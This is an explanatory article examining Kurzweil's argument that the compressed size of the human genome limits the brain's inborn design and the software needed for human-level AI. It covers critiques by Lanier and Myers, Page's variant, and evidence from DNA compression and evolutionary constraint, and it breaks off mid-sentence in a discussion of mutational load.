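# The genome information argument: what the size of human DNA says about how much design a brain, or an AI, requires

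## Background: genomes, brains and the length of a description

The genome information argument uses the size of human DNA to estimate how much design a human brain contains, and from that, how much software a machine of human-level intelligence would need. The human genome, the complete sequence of a person's DNA, fits in less than a gigabyte. The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil concluded that the brain's inborn design must also be compact, and that the software for a comparable machine need not be vast. Biologists answered that DNA is not a design for a brain, and that development and environment shape much of the brain. People in this debate often confuse four questions: how much information the genome holds, what else it takes to turn a genome into a brain, how much of an adult brain comes from learning, and how hard a short program would be to find even if one exists.

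### The software objection

Kurzweil was answering a particular critic, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. By the late 1990s Kurzweil and other forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, were extrapolating Moore's law, the doubling of computing power per dollar roughly every year and a half, to predict when a computer would match the processing power of a brain. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) objected that they had overlooked the need to write the software, and that humans had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software".

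This is the software objection. In support of it, Lanier called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that programs hardly improve as computers get faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching, while his new one, though far faster in every respect, had to run overnight. One reason is that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time a program takes to solve it. Another is what Lanier called brittleness. A small mismatch between two pieces of software can stop the whole system, and large programs fill up with old code that nobody dares to remove. Lanier did not expect evolving programs to solve these problems. In his view, a decade of work on evolved software had produced some impressive isolated results but had not made software in general any better.

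Kurzweil (2001) replied to the manifesto in *One Half of an Argument*, also published on the website Edge. He agreed that brain-level hardware was a "necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected such hardware to cost $1,000 by 2020 and thought the software would take until around 2030. He argued that programmers' productivity was also growing exponentially, though it doubled only about every six years, compared with every year for processors. His main example was speech recognition software. In 1985, a $5,000 package recognized 1,000 words, and by 2001 a $50 package recognized 100,000.

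This settles little, because the six-year figure was Kurzweil's own estimate, illustrated with his own teams' output, and Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition had improved. Two other parts of Kurzweil's reply matter more. He denied that software must become dramatically more complex, and therefore more brittle, to emulate a brain, because methods such as neural networks can organise themselves to produce behaviour that no designer wrote down. He also pointed to the genome as proof that the brain's starting design is modest in size.

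Kurzweil later summarised the view he was opposing as a demand for "trillions of lines of code". This is narrower than Lanier's complaint because it is only about length, and the small size of the genome bears directly on length. Lanier mainly doubted whether anyone knew what to write, which can be as hard to know for a short program as for a long one.

### Genomes and brains

DNA is a long molecule shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a base pair, made of two chemical units called bases. There are four bases, A, C, G and T. A pairs only with T, and C only with G, so the base on one side determines the base on the other, and each rung has four possible values. Nurk and colleagues (2022) put the length of a human genome at 3.055 billion base pairs, in a sequence that filled in the 8% still missing from the reference biologists had used since 2000. This length is for one set of chromosomes.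 Most cells carry two nearly identical sets, one from each parent.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a related molecule, RNA, usually as the template for a protein. Gene regulation is the control of which genes are active, in which cells, when and how strongly. Much of it works through proteins that attach to the DNA near a gene and make the cell copy that gene more or less often. These proteins are themselves products of genes, so one gene can turn many others on or off. A neuron and a liver cell from the same person have nearly identical DNA but differ because different genes are active in them.

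Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the brain. A typical neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a single fibre, the axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Synapses vary in strength and change with experience.

The number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Textbooks long gave 100 billion, a figure for which Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could find no clear source. The more recent standard of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely estimated from those four brains that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion by the same method. Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, nonetheless defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The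 dispute hardly matters for the genome argument, because all these estimates round to 10^11 to the nearest power of ten.

Synapse counts are rougher. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) lists published figures from about 1,000 synapses per neuron to nearly 30,000, and cites a standard textbook for a total of about 10^14, or 100 trillion. The best direct evidence covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) used electron microscopy on samples from five young men's brains and estimated an average of 164 trillion synapses in that region. The whole brain must have more, so 10^14 is if anything low, but it is close enough as an order of magnitude.

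### Bits, compression and description length

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Two bits settle a choice among four, and *n* bits settle a choice among 2^*n*. A byte is eight bits, a gigabyte is a billion bytes and a petabyte is a million gigabytes. Since a base pair has four possible values, it holds at most 2 bits, so 3.055 billion base pairs hold at most about 0.76 gigabytes.

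A list of the brain's connections is far bigger than the genome. Nowinski calculated that an entry for one synapse, recording only which two neurons meet and at which of their terminals, takes 14 bytes. For 86 billion neurons, the list takes up 0.6 petabytes if each has 1,000 synapses and 6 petabytes if each has 10,000. That is roughly 800,000 to 8 million times the size of the genome. Either the list has a much shorter description, or much of its content comes from somewhere other than the genome, or both. Most of the argument is about how much of the difference each explains.

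Compression means finding a shorter description. Lossless compression allows exact recovery of the original, as when a zip file unpacks into the same document. Lossy compression discards detail that the user can do without, as a JPEG does with a photograph. Reducing a brain map to a list of connections is an extreme example of lossy compression. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice, with about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. The record of that piece takes up 1.4 petabytes. At Nowinski's 14 bytes per synapse, a list of its connections would need about 2 gigabytes. The list would omit the shape of every cell and the strength of every synapse, so whether it is adequate depends on its purpose.

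The size of a file depends on its format as well as on the object it describes. Description length, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity, is an attempt to remove the effect of the format. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object on a given machine. Numbers are the easiest way to see how far this can differ from the length of a list.

The first million digits of pi take up about 415,000 bytes even when tightly packed, because each digit has ten possible values and so needs about 3.3 bits. But a program of a few hundred bytes can calculate them, so their description length is a few hundred bytes at most. A billion digits would need almost the same program, with a larger number in it.

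The results of a million fair coin tosses take a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, to write down, and there is almost certainly no much shorter program that produces them. There are 2^*n* possible sequences of *n* tosses. A program is a string of bits, and fewer than 2^(*n*−*c*+1) strings are at least *c* bits shorter than the sequence. Each program produces at most one sequence, so the share of sequences that have such a program is below 2^(1−*c*). With *c* at 21, fewer than one sequence in a million can be shortened by even 21 of its million bits.

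Producing a million coin tosses takes a much shorter description than specifying one particular sequence, because a one-line program attached to a source of randomness will do. Similarly, an exact copy of one person's synapses may have no short description, but a recipe for a healthy brain, different in its details every time, could still be brief.

Description length has two limitations. First, no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary object, or even confirm that a given program is the shortest. An ordinary zip program, for example, would treat the digits of pi as random because it would never discover the formula that generates them. So a short description proves that an object is simple, but failing to find one is little evidence that the object is complex. Second, description length measures only the size of the program, not how long it takes to run or how much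 work it takes to find.

### The decoder

The phrase "on a given machine" in the definition above matters because a description is useless without a decoder, which is whatever turns the description into the thing described. The few hundred bytes that yield pi are enough only because the computer already has a programming language installed, and the software behind that language may take up many megabytes.

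Mathematicians have a partial remedy. Suppose that machine B has a short program for some object and machine A cannot run it. One can write an interpreter, a program that makes A behave like B, and put it in front of B's program. In symbols,

K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*,

where K_A(*x*) and K_B(*x*) are the description lengths of the object *x* on the two machines and *c* is the length of the interpreter. The constant *c* depends on the two machines and is the same for every object. For very long objects it soon becomes negligible, which is why theorists are usually content to ignore it.

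For a single object of fixed size, we have to check how large *c* is before ignoring it. A machine could be built with the complete text of *War and Peace* inside it and print the novel whenever it receives a 1. On that machine, the novel has a description one bit long. The inequality still holds, but the interpreter that lets an ordinary computer imitate the machine has to include the novel, so the novel's information is counted in *c* instead.

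A genome's decoder is a living cell, at first a fertilised egg, together with the laws of physics. DNA builds nothing on its own. Kurzweil treats the size of the genome as a limit on the brain's design, which assumes that this decoder contributes little that is specific to brains. His biological critics dispute that assumption, arguing that the cell itself would take a lot of information to describe.

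### Inborn design and learned content

Inborn design is the state of a brain before it learns from experience, including its rules for learning. Learned content is what the brain then acquires. A child who grows up in Lyon speaks French, but would have spoken Japanese if she had grown up in Osaka. Her French words are learned content. Whatever enabled her to learn either language, including how her synapses change with use, is inborn design. Some inborn features appear only at puberty, and a fetus already learns something of its mother's voice, so birth does not mark the boundary between the two.

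The rules for description length make it possible to say where the genome's size enters. Given the genome, the decoder, a full record of everything that reached the senses and a record of every chance event in the brain's growth, one could in principle reconstruct an adult brain. Hence, give or take a few bits for joining the parts together,

K(adult brain) ≤ genome + decoder + experience + chance,

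with each term on the right standing for the length of its own description. Only the first is known to be under a gigabyte. Kurzweil did not claim otherwise: he wrote that the brain's wiring includes a great deal of randomness, that its connections organise themselves as a person meets the world, and that it is the "initial design" whose program is "not extreme in its complexity". His conclusion for AI depends on the same division. Engineers would have to write the counterpart of the inborn design, and the machine would have to get the rest from data.

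## Kurzweil's argument, premise by premise

Kurzweil gave the best-known version of his argument in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of smarter-than-human machines. Priya Ganapati reported the calculation in the *Wired* article *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which Kurzweil gave as about 800 million bytes (the exact figure is 750 million). Removing redundancies and applying lossless compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes. About half of that is for the brain, and Kurzweil equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code, which allows 25 bytes, or 25 typed characters, per line.

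### The premises

With the steps he left unspoken filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. (Measurement)
2. A base pair holds at most 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. (Arithmetic)
3. Much of the sequence is redundant, and lossless compression can reduce it to about 50 million bytes. (Estimate)
4. About half of the compressed genome, 25 million bytes, concerns the brain. (Estimate)
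5. The decoder, meaning the living cell and the laws of physics, adds little information that is specific to brains. (Assumption)
6. The brain's inborn design therefore has a description of about 25 million bytes. (Inference)
7. A computer program for the same design would take up about as many bytes, at 25 bytes a line. (Assumption)
8. About a million lines of code are therefore enough for the inborn design of a machine comparable to a brain, which would still have to learn. (Conclusion)

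Only the first of these comes from a laboratory. Ganapati's report does not mention the decoder, but Kurzweil had considered it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He listed the proteins that control which genes are active, the ribosomes (the molecular machines that assemble proteins) and many enzymes, and judged that counting them would not significantly change the order of magnitude. Much of his biological critics' case depends on rejecting that judgement.

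Kurzweil gave the brain's share of the genome as a fraction without explanation, both in 2005, when he put it at slightly more than half, and in 2010. It is hard to see how anyone could divide a genome this way, because a neuron needs the genes that keep every cell alive as much as it needs the genes specific to neurons, and a complete design for a brain would have to include both. But counting the whole genome only doubles his estimate, to two million lines of code.

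The conversion into lines of code also gives too low a figure, because it compares a compressed genome with uncompressed code. A zip program typically shrinks source code to about a quarter of its size, so 25 million compressed bytes correspond to about 100 million bytes of ordinary code, or four million lines.

The assumption that a program would be about as long as the genetic description is a more serious problem. The theory of description length guarantees only a program as long as the genome plus an interpreter that makes a computer behave like a fertilised egg and its surroundings. That program would simulate an embryo growing a brain, whereas Kurzweil expected engineers to work out the brain's methods and express them directly in code. The size of the genome does not show whether such code would be shorter or longer than the genome. It could be shorter because a computer does not have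 to grow or feed itself, or longer because chemistry may easily do things that are awkward to program.

Kurzweil did not need a precise figure, however, to answer the claim that trillions of lines of code are required. At 25 bytes per line, the whole genome corresponds to 30 million lines before any compression or halving. A single trillion lines would fill 25 trillion bytes, about 33,000 times as much. Both of Kurzweil's estimates could be badly wrong and the claim would still look absurd, unless the decoder contributes an enormous amount of information or the design becomes enormously longer when rewritten as software.

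### How the figure changed

By 2010 Kurzweil had been using the argument for more than a decade. It appears in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his 2001 reply to Lanier on Edge, his *Partisan Review* piece *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), *The Singularity Is Near*, and Kurzweil (2007), a talk published in a journal of Terasem, a group interested in extending human life through technology. The number of bytes he gave varied.

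| Year | Whole genome, reduced | Brain's share | Kurzweil's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 23 million | not given | Leaving out the 97% of DNA that does not code for proteins |
| 2001 | 23 million | not given | Eliminating redundancies |
| 2002 | not given | 12 million | Eliminating redundancies |
| 2005 | 30 to 100 million | slightly more than half | Compression |
| 2007 | 50 to 100 million | not given | Lossless compression, with non-coding DNA included |
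| 2010 | 50 million | 25 million | Eliminating redundancies and lossless compression |

In 1999 Kurzweil wrote that 97% of the genome produced no proteins and appeared to be useless. The remaining 3% of the genome's 750 million bytes is 22.5 million, which rounds to his figure of 23 million. Two years later, in his reply to Lanier, he kept the number but explained it differently, as what remains of the genome after removing redundancies such as Alu, a sequence with hundreds of thousands of copies.

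Leaving out non-coding DNA discards information, on the theory that it does nothing, whereas repeats can be removed without losing information if the position of each copy is recorded. The Alu repeat accounts for little of the reduction. By Kurzweil's figures from 1999, it is 300 letters long and occurs 300,000 times, for a total of 90 million letters, or 3% of the genome. Deleting every copy but one would leave about 97% of the genome, but the calculation requires reducing it to 3%, so other repeats would have to supply nearly all the rest of the reduction.

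The 12 million bytes of 2002 are probably half of the same 23 million. Kurzweil wrote there that a genome of "only twelve million bytes" specifies the brain, and half is the share he later assigned to it. (The printed text gives the full genome as 800 billion bytes, an obvious slip for million.)

The later figures are higher, and the 2007 talk suggests why. In it, Kurzweil said that so-called junk DNA "isn't junk" because it affects gene expression, and he included it in what he compressed. This corrected the assumption behind the 1999 figure, but it also made the argument depend on how far the full sequence will compress, which is a question for genetics. The lower end of his range rose from 30 million in 2005 to 50 million in 2007, and by 2010 he gave 50 million as his only estimate.

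In 1999, 2001, 2005 and 2007, Kurzweil said the reduced genome was smaller than Microsoft Word, even as his estimate of its size grew from 23 million bytes to as many as 100 million. His 2001 figure of 23 million bytes covers the whole body, while his nearly identical 2010 figure of 25 million covers only the brain. These changes are too small to matter against the claim that a brain needs trillions of lines of code, but they make "a million lines" look like a convenient and fairly low value from a range.

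### What Kurzweil did not claim

Kurzweil offered these figures as the size of the brain's initial design, not of a finished brain. His reply to Lanier had already limited the claim to a design that starts from randomness and organises itself. In the 2007 talk he distinguished the brain's design from the brain "as it's manifested" in a mature person. He estimated that describing the state of a mature brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, and that the design was about a billion times simpler.

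Kurzweil illustrated the difference with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that comes from one short formula, *z* → *z*² + *c*. To draw it, a computer takes each point *c* on the page, starts with *z* at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. The point belongs to the set if *z* does not grow without limit. An image of the set can fill billions of bytes, but he put the length of its design at six letters.

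The formula for the Mandelbrot set fixes every detail of the result, as a formula for pi fixes every digit. A mature brain also contains what experience and chance have added. Kurzweil allowed for this when he compared the genome to the description of a "probabilistic" fractal, and when he described the brain filling up with meaningful information as a child learns to walk, talk and catch a ball. The Mandelbrot set therefore illustrates how a brain's initial structure might grow from a short recipe, but it does not account for the knowledge that comes later.

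Kurzweil did not propose to get the brain's design from DNA. He planned to study the brain's hundreds of regions one at a time, with scanners and laboratory data, and to write algorithms that do the same job as each region. His favourite example of this approach was the work of Lloyd Watts, who combined the findings of dozens of neurobiologists into a working model of about fifteen regions of the human auditory system. According to Kurzweil's 2002 account, the model performed much like human listeners on hearing tests and could pick out a voice coming from a particular place. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil also rejected two other shortcuts. He did not expect anyone to program intelligence link by link, as in CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, or simulated evolution to produce human-level intelligence by itself.

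In this plan, the genome figure serves only as a reason to expect that the work will end, because the brain's design is limited in size. Researchers cannot learn the design itself from the figure.

### How the 2010 talk became a plan to decode DNA

Readers of *Wired* could easily have missed this. Ganapati's article began with the news that reverse-engineering the brain to simulate it on computers might be only a decade away. It then turned to hardware, with an estimate by Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher, that simulating the cortex would need a machine with 3.2 petabytes of memory. Near the end, Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the human brain. Kurzweil's arithmetic followed, beginning with the statement that the design of the brain is in the genome.

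The article did not mention that Kurzweil was answering a demand for trillions of lines. Without that context, the arithmetic looks like an outline of how to read the genome, work out the brain from it, and write the simulation. The article did include two corrections to that impression. It quoted Kurzweil as saying that the aim was to understand the brain's principles of operation and "not necessarily to build a grand simulation", and it reported his warning that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. Modha's figure could have been a third correction, because a short program can need a vast memory to run in, and 3.2 petabytes is more than 100 million times 25 million bytes.

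PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, read the arithmetic as a proposed method for producing a brain. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he quoted the passage from *Wired* and wrote that its statement about the genome was Kurzweil's "fundamental premise" and was false. He wrote that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain, and would first have to work out how to predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence.

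Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids (the units from which cells build proteins). He reckoned that Kurzweil's calculation would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But biologists had learned what RHEB does only by experiment, altering one protein and measuring the effect on others, and nobody could have deduced it from the sequence.

This is a serious difficulty for computing a brain from DNA, but it doesn't undermine a limit on the length of the design, because a text has the same length whether or not anyone can read it. Myers also argued that the design is not in the genome, because development adds to it. That objection does bear on Kurzweil's argument, which assumes that the decoder adds little.

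Kurzweil replied within days, and Myers quoted the reply at length in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. Kurzweil wrote that he had predicted people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He added that the genome was one of several arguments that the brain's design is less complex than some theorists believed, and "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering".

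His earlier writings support him on both points. His reply to Lanier had already put the software at around 2030 and described the region-by-region plan. The *Wired* story also changed. HITB's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2030* (2010), a repost dated 16 August, has the same opening but with "two decades" instead of one. Myers replied that he did not care about the date, because his complaint was that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists already knew about the brain or how quickly they were learning.

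Critics continued to encounter the argument in shortened forms. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had challenged his predictions while citing only a 2001 essay and ignoring the arguments in the 2005 book.

Sejnowski's agreement deserves some caution. He ran the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, so his support would count for more than another futurist's. But Ganapati gave it in a single sentence of paraphrase, without his words or reasons, and a million lines "to simulate the human brain" could refer to the inborn design, a general simulator of neurons, or something else. Sejnowski was certainly optimistic about reverse-engineering the brain, but that optimism did not depend on any count of lines. In *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, an article from April 2010, Sejnowski (2010) expected understanding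 of the brain to lead to devices such as cars that drive better than people. Myers took the report at face value and wrote that he was very disappointed in Sejnowski.

### The argument from repeated modules

Kurzweil's answer to Myers also included an argument that does not rely on the genome, which is that the brain's anatomy is repetitive. By his account, the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps people learn physical skills, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. The cortex repeats a considerably more complex module, which he described as a pattern recogniser, about a billion times. A designer would have to describe each module only once, then give the number of copies and the rules for connecting them.

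In the 2007 talk, Kurzweil had estimated the cerebellum's design at a few tens of thousands of bytes. The recipe was to make four types of neuron, arrange them into one module, repeat it ten billion times, and add random variation within certain limits. He presented this as a summary of the genome's contents, but the evidence for it is anatomical, and he did not explain how he got the number of bytes. If he was right, the design of a region with more than half of the brain's neurons takes up roughly a thousandth of the 25 million bytes. The number of neurons in a region would then be almost no guide to how much design it needs.

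The wiring between modules can be complex even if the modules themselves are repeated. Ganapati's article gives the cortex 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses, or 22 neurons and 220,000 synapses for each of a billion modules. 22 neurons can form only 462 one-way pairs. Even if each neuron formed ten synapses with every other neuron in its module, fewer than 5,000 of the module's synapses would be internal. The other 98% must connect it with neurons elsewhere. A description of one module therefore leaves out nearly all of the cortex's connections, which make a list of the brain's wiring so long. Kurzweil acknowledged that the interconnections contain information, but replied that their pattern is massively redundant too. His argument depends on that claim far more than on the number of modules.

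Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but objected that the copies are not identical. Pyramidal neurons, the main type of cell in the cortex, are instantly recognisable as a type, but each is "as unique as a snowflake". He wrote that these differences matter and that the genome does not specify them, just as it contains no blueprint for the branching of a pyramidal neuron's dendrites. A cortex of identical neurons would not work, let alone reproduce a particular person's brain, such as Kurzweil's.

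Myers is plainly right about the brain of a particular person, but Kurzweil's figure was for a generic design. The two disagree less about the generic brain than their tone suggests. Kurzweil's 2007 recipe already included random variation, so he was not proposing identical copies. If the genome does not specify the differences between neurons, as Myers held, then a healthy brain does not need any particular set of them specified in advance. Those differences must come from chance, the interactions of growing cells, or experience.

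If the differences can be random within simple limits, Kurzweil's recipe hardly gets longer. If they have to suit each neuron's position and partners, an engineer must also supply the process that produces this fit, which the module's description leaves out. Myers did not estimate how long a description of that process would be, and Kurzweil offered only his claim that the connections are redundant.

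### Larry Page's version

Google co-founder Larry Page drew a different conclusion from the same fact at the February 2007 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to Modha (2007), in *Google and AI*, Page guessed that the brain's algorithms were not all that complicated and that a lot of computing power would eventually approximate them. He reasoned that human DNA is about 600 megabytes compressed, smaller than any modern operating system, and that it includes whatever is needed to start up a brain.

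Kurzweil used the genome to argue that the software would be of manageable length. Page went further and guessed from it that the difficulty of AI would lie in computation rather than in "clever algorithms". That inference is weaker, because a short algorithm can still be hard to find.

His argument also relied on much weaker assumptions about genetics than Kurzweil's did. At 25 bytes a line, 600 megabytes would be 24 million lines, which is still small enough for his purpose. His figure implies that compression removes about a fifth of the genome's raw 750 million bytes, while Kurzweil's 50 million implies that it removes more than nine-tenths.

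## How much information the human genome carries

Kurzweil's 50 million bytes could refer to any of several quantities. The genome's raw capacity is the most information its base pairs can hold. Its lossless size is the length of the shortest file from which a program can restore every base. The functional fraction is the share of the sequence that matters to the organism, and only part of that share affects the brain.

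A genome of 3.1 billion base pairs has a raw capacity of 775 megabytes (MB, or millions of bytes). The sequence that Nurk and colleagues published had no Y chromosome. A later version, which researchers now use to test DNA compressors, includes one and has 3.117 billion bases, or 779 MB.

### Lossless compression

A DNA compressor moves along the sequence and predicts each base by giving the four possible bases probabilities. It then records the actual base in −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave that base. If the sequence had no pattern, the compressor could do no better than give every base a probability of one quarter and use 2 bits for each, but any pattern that improves its predictions shortens the file.

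The best published result for the complete human genome is about 539 MB, or 1.38 bits per base, which Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024) reported in *JARVIS3*. That is about 31% below the raw capacity of 2 bits per base. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* (2026) used the kind of model that generates text, trained on DNA instead, and reached 1.47 bits per base, or about 573 MB. In *Hecate*, Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026) prioritized speed over maximum compression and reached a little over 600 MB, though their file also preserved line breaks and other formatting. They left ordinary zip programs out of their main comparison because those programs needed more than the 2 bits per base that simply packing four bases into each byte requires.

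Compressing the genome to Kurzweil's 50 MB would require 0.13 bits per base, less than a tenth of the lowest rate achieved so far. Progress has also been slow. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, added a neural network to an existing compressor and reduced the compressed size of an older version of the human genome from 580 MB to 561 MB. The 2024 record beat the previous one by about 4 MB.

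None of this proves that a 50 MB file is impossible, because a compressor gives only an upper limit on description length, and that limit can be far too high. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, tested 117 programs on sixteen files, including one of apparently random data. General-purpose compressors could hardly shrink that file. But one entry tried 65,536 possible starting values for a common random-number generator, found the one that had produced the file, and stored the whole file in 14 bytes. The same method failed on a second file, made with a different starting value.

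A genome is very unlikely to have a hidden short description, because no formula generated it. Copying errors and chemical damage have altered it for hundreds of millions of years. Where these changes made no difference to the organism, the resulting sequence is much like a record of coin tosses, which almost never has a short description.

Much smaller figures appear in the literature. In *Genome Compression Against a Reference*, Laud, Menghani and Keralapura (2020) took a tool that stores a person's genome in about 4 MB and reduced the size by another 11%. These programs record only the differences between one person's genome and a reference genome, and any two people differ at less than 1% of positions. The recipient must already have the reference, which contains nearly all the information. The compressed size therefore measures how much people's genomes differ. It also shows that a person's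 second set of chromosomes adds only a few megabytes of information to the first.

Even with a close relative's genome as a reference, the compressed human genome is larger than 50 MB. Silva and colleagues compressed it using the gorilla genome as the reference, leaving out the Y chromosome, and reduced it to 5.2% of the original file size. The original file used one byte for each base, so the compressed version still took up roughly 150 MB.

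### Why repeats save so little

Kurzweil expected much better compression because of repeats such as Alu. He was right about the repetition but understated it. He counted 300,000 copies of Alu, while geneticists now count more than a million, which make up about a tenth of the genome. Repeats of all kinds account for around half.

The copies are not identical, however. Alu is a transposable element, a stretch of DNA that can spread to new places in the genome, and each copy picks up mutations independently once it has landed. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) uses a rate of 2.2 changes per billion bases per year for DNA that evolution does not preserve. Many Alus landed around 45 million years ago, and at that rate each has changed at about one base in ten.

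A compressor has to record those changes. Szewczyk and Rahmann give the approximate cost per base of describing a copy when a fraction *p* of its bases differ from the original:

h₂(*p*) + *p* log₂ 3, where h₂(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*).

The h₂ term is the number of bits per base needed to record which bases have changed, and *p* log₂ 3 is the number needed to record which of the three other bases replaced each one. With *p* at 0.1, the total is 0.63 bits per base, so a 300-base Alu takes about 24 bytes instead of 75. A million such copies still need 24 MB, nearly half of Kurzweil's 50 MB for the entire genome. Older repeats compress less. If one base in five has changed, as happens after roughly 100 million years, each base needs 1.04 bits, and knowing the original reduces the storage by only about half.

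The programs that hold the records already exploit this kind of imperfect repetition. When the last dozen or so bases match an earlier stretch, the program of Sousa and colleagues starts to predict that the sequence will continue as it did before. It keeps a count of its correct predictions, *N*ₕ, and its wrong ones, *N*ₘ, and gives the next predicted base a probability of

(*N*ₕ + 1) / (*N*ₕ + *N*ₘ + 2).

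After 90 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, this probability is 0.89. A correct prediction then takes 0.16 bits to encode and a wrong one 4.8 bits, for an average of 0.63, which matches the formula. The program stops using a repeat when its predictions become too unreliable. So the best compressors already use the repeats, but the copies no longer have enough in common for compression to get anywhere near 50 MB.

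### The functional fraction

A figure of the same order as Kurzweil's is defensible if the compression is lossy. If a stretch of DNA only separates its neighbours, a recipe for a human could replace its sequence with an instruction to insert, say, 2,000 bases of any kind. The recipe would still have to specify the functional fraction of the genome, and the best evidence for the size of that fraction comes from comparing species.

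Mutations occur throughout the genome. Carriers of a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants, so the mutation tends to disappear, a process called purifying selection. The bases that matter therefore change more slowly than the rest. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes this as a survivorship bias. Researchers align the genomes of different species and look for DNA that has changed less than they estimate it would have if no change mattered. They call such DNA constrained.

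Rands and colleagues measured constrained DNA using insertions and deletions of bases. In DNA that does nothing, these changes fall more or less at random, so a simple model can predict how often long stretches will escape them. Real genomes contain many more long untouched stretches than the model predicts, and the researchers calculated the amount of constrained DNA from the size of this excess. As a check, they looked at old transposable elements that humans share with other mammals, and virtually all of these show the pattern expected of DNA that does nothing.

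Rands and colleagues found that the amount of constrained sequence they detected depended heavily on which species they compared. Humans and mice share about 69 million bases of it, or 2.2% of the human genome, while humans and horses share about 111 million. Closer species share more because DNA gains and loses function over time. Protein-coding sequence is very stable, but they estimated that half of today's constrained non-coding sequence has been gained or lost within about 130 million years. A comparison with mice therefore misses DNA that has become functional in the human lineage or stopped being functional in the mouse lineage. To correct for this, they extrapolated the trend to zero distance between species and estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is constrained today, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant,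 which is plausible, but they acknowledge that they could not formally justify it.

Other methods give broadly similar figures. In 2010, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compared humans with 33 other mammals and found constrained elements covering about 7% of the genome. The Zoonomia project later compared 240 mammal species, enough to score individual bases. One of its 2023 papers, *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, estimates that about 13% of bases are under some degree of constraint, although researchers could confidently identify only 3.5% as constrained when they applied a strict statistical test to each base.

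Newer work also supports the idea that some functional DNA evolved too recently to appear in comparisons across all mammals. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found regulatory elements, stretches of DNA that help control genes, that are constrained specifically in primates. Data from 141,456 people suggest that natural selection is still removing harmful mutations from these elements.

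At 2 bits per base, 8% of the genome is 62 MB. Rands and colleagues' range is equivalent to 55 to 72 MB, and 13% is about 100 MB. These figures happen to match Kurzweil's 2007 range, but his stated method, lossless compression, gives more than 500 MB. His 1999 method of leaving out non-coding DNA was closer to the right idea, although it discarded too much.

The 62 MB figure needs two corrections, which partly offset each other. Two bits per base is too many, because many functional bases can change without effect, since several three-base codes often stand for the same amino acid. But the recipe also needs to record how much filler goes between the functional pieces, which would take about 2 MB for the 1.35 million elements found in 2010. Further lossless compression would not save much. "Protein is incompressible", a 1999 paper cited by Szewczyk and Rahmann, found that looking at more of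 the preceding amino acids soon stops helping to predict the next one.

### The dispute over 80%

In 2012, ENCODE, a consortium that catalogues biochemical activity in human DNA, reported a much larger figure. It found at least one sign of such activity in about 80% of the genome and called this DNA functional. The signs included cells copying the DNA into RNA, proteins attaching to it, and its packaging being open.

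Rands and colleagues objected that ENCODE's result depends on which experiments researchers run and where they set the threshold for a positive result. They also questioned whether introns, stretches inside genes that cells copy into RNA and then cut out, should count as functional merely because cells copy them. Biochemical tests do have the advantage that they can detect functions that evolved too recently to show up in comparisons between species. But the extrapolation to 8.2% was designed to include recent functions too, and it was still only about a tenth of ENCODE's figure.

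Most of the disagreement is about what "functional" means. A protein may attach to a stretch of DNA by chance, with no effect on the person. For the genome information argument, a base matters only if changing it would change the organism, because otherwise a description of the organism can leave it out. Evolutionary constraint is a better measure of this than protein binding.

The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur argued in 2017 that at most 25% of the genome can be functional, because a population can survive only so many harmful mutations. Each child has roughly 70 new mutations. The larger the functional fraction, the more of them do harm, and the more children each couple must have to replace those whom selection removes. In the standard model, where each mutation does harm independently of the others, a couple needs 2e^*U* children on average, where *U* is the number of new harmful mutations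 per child.

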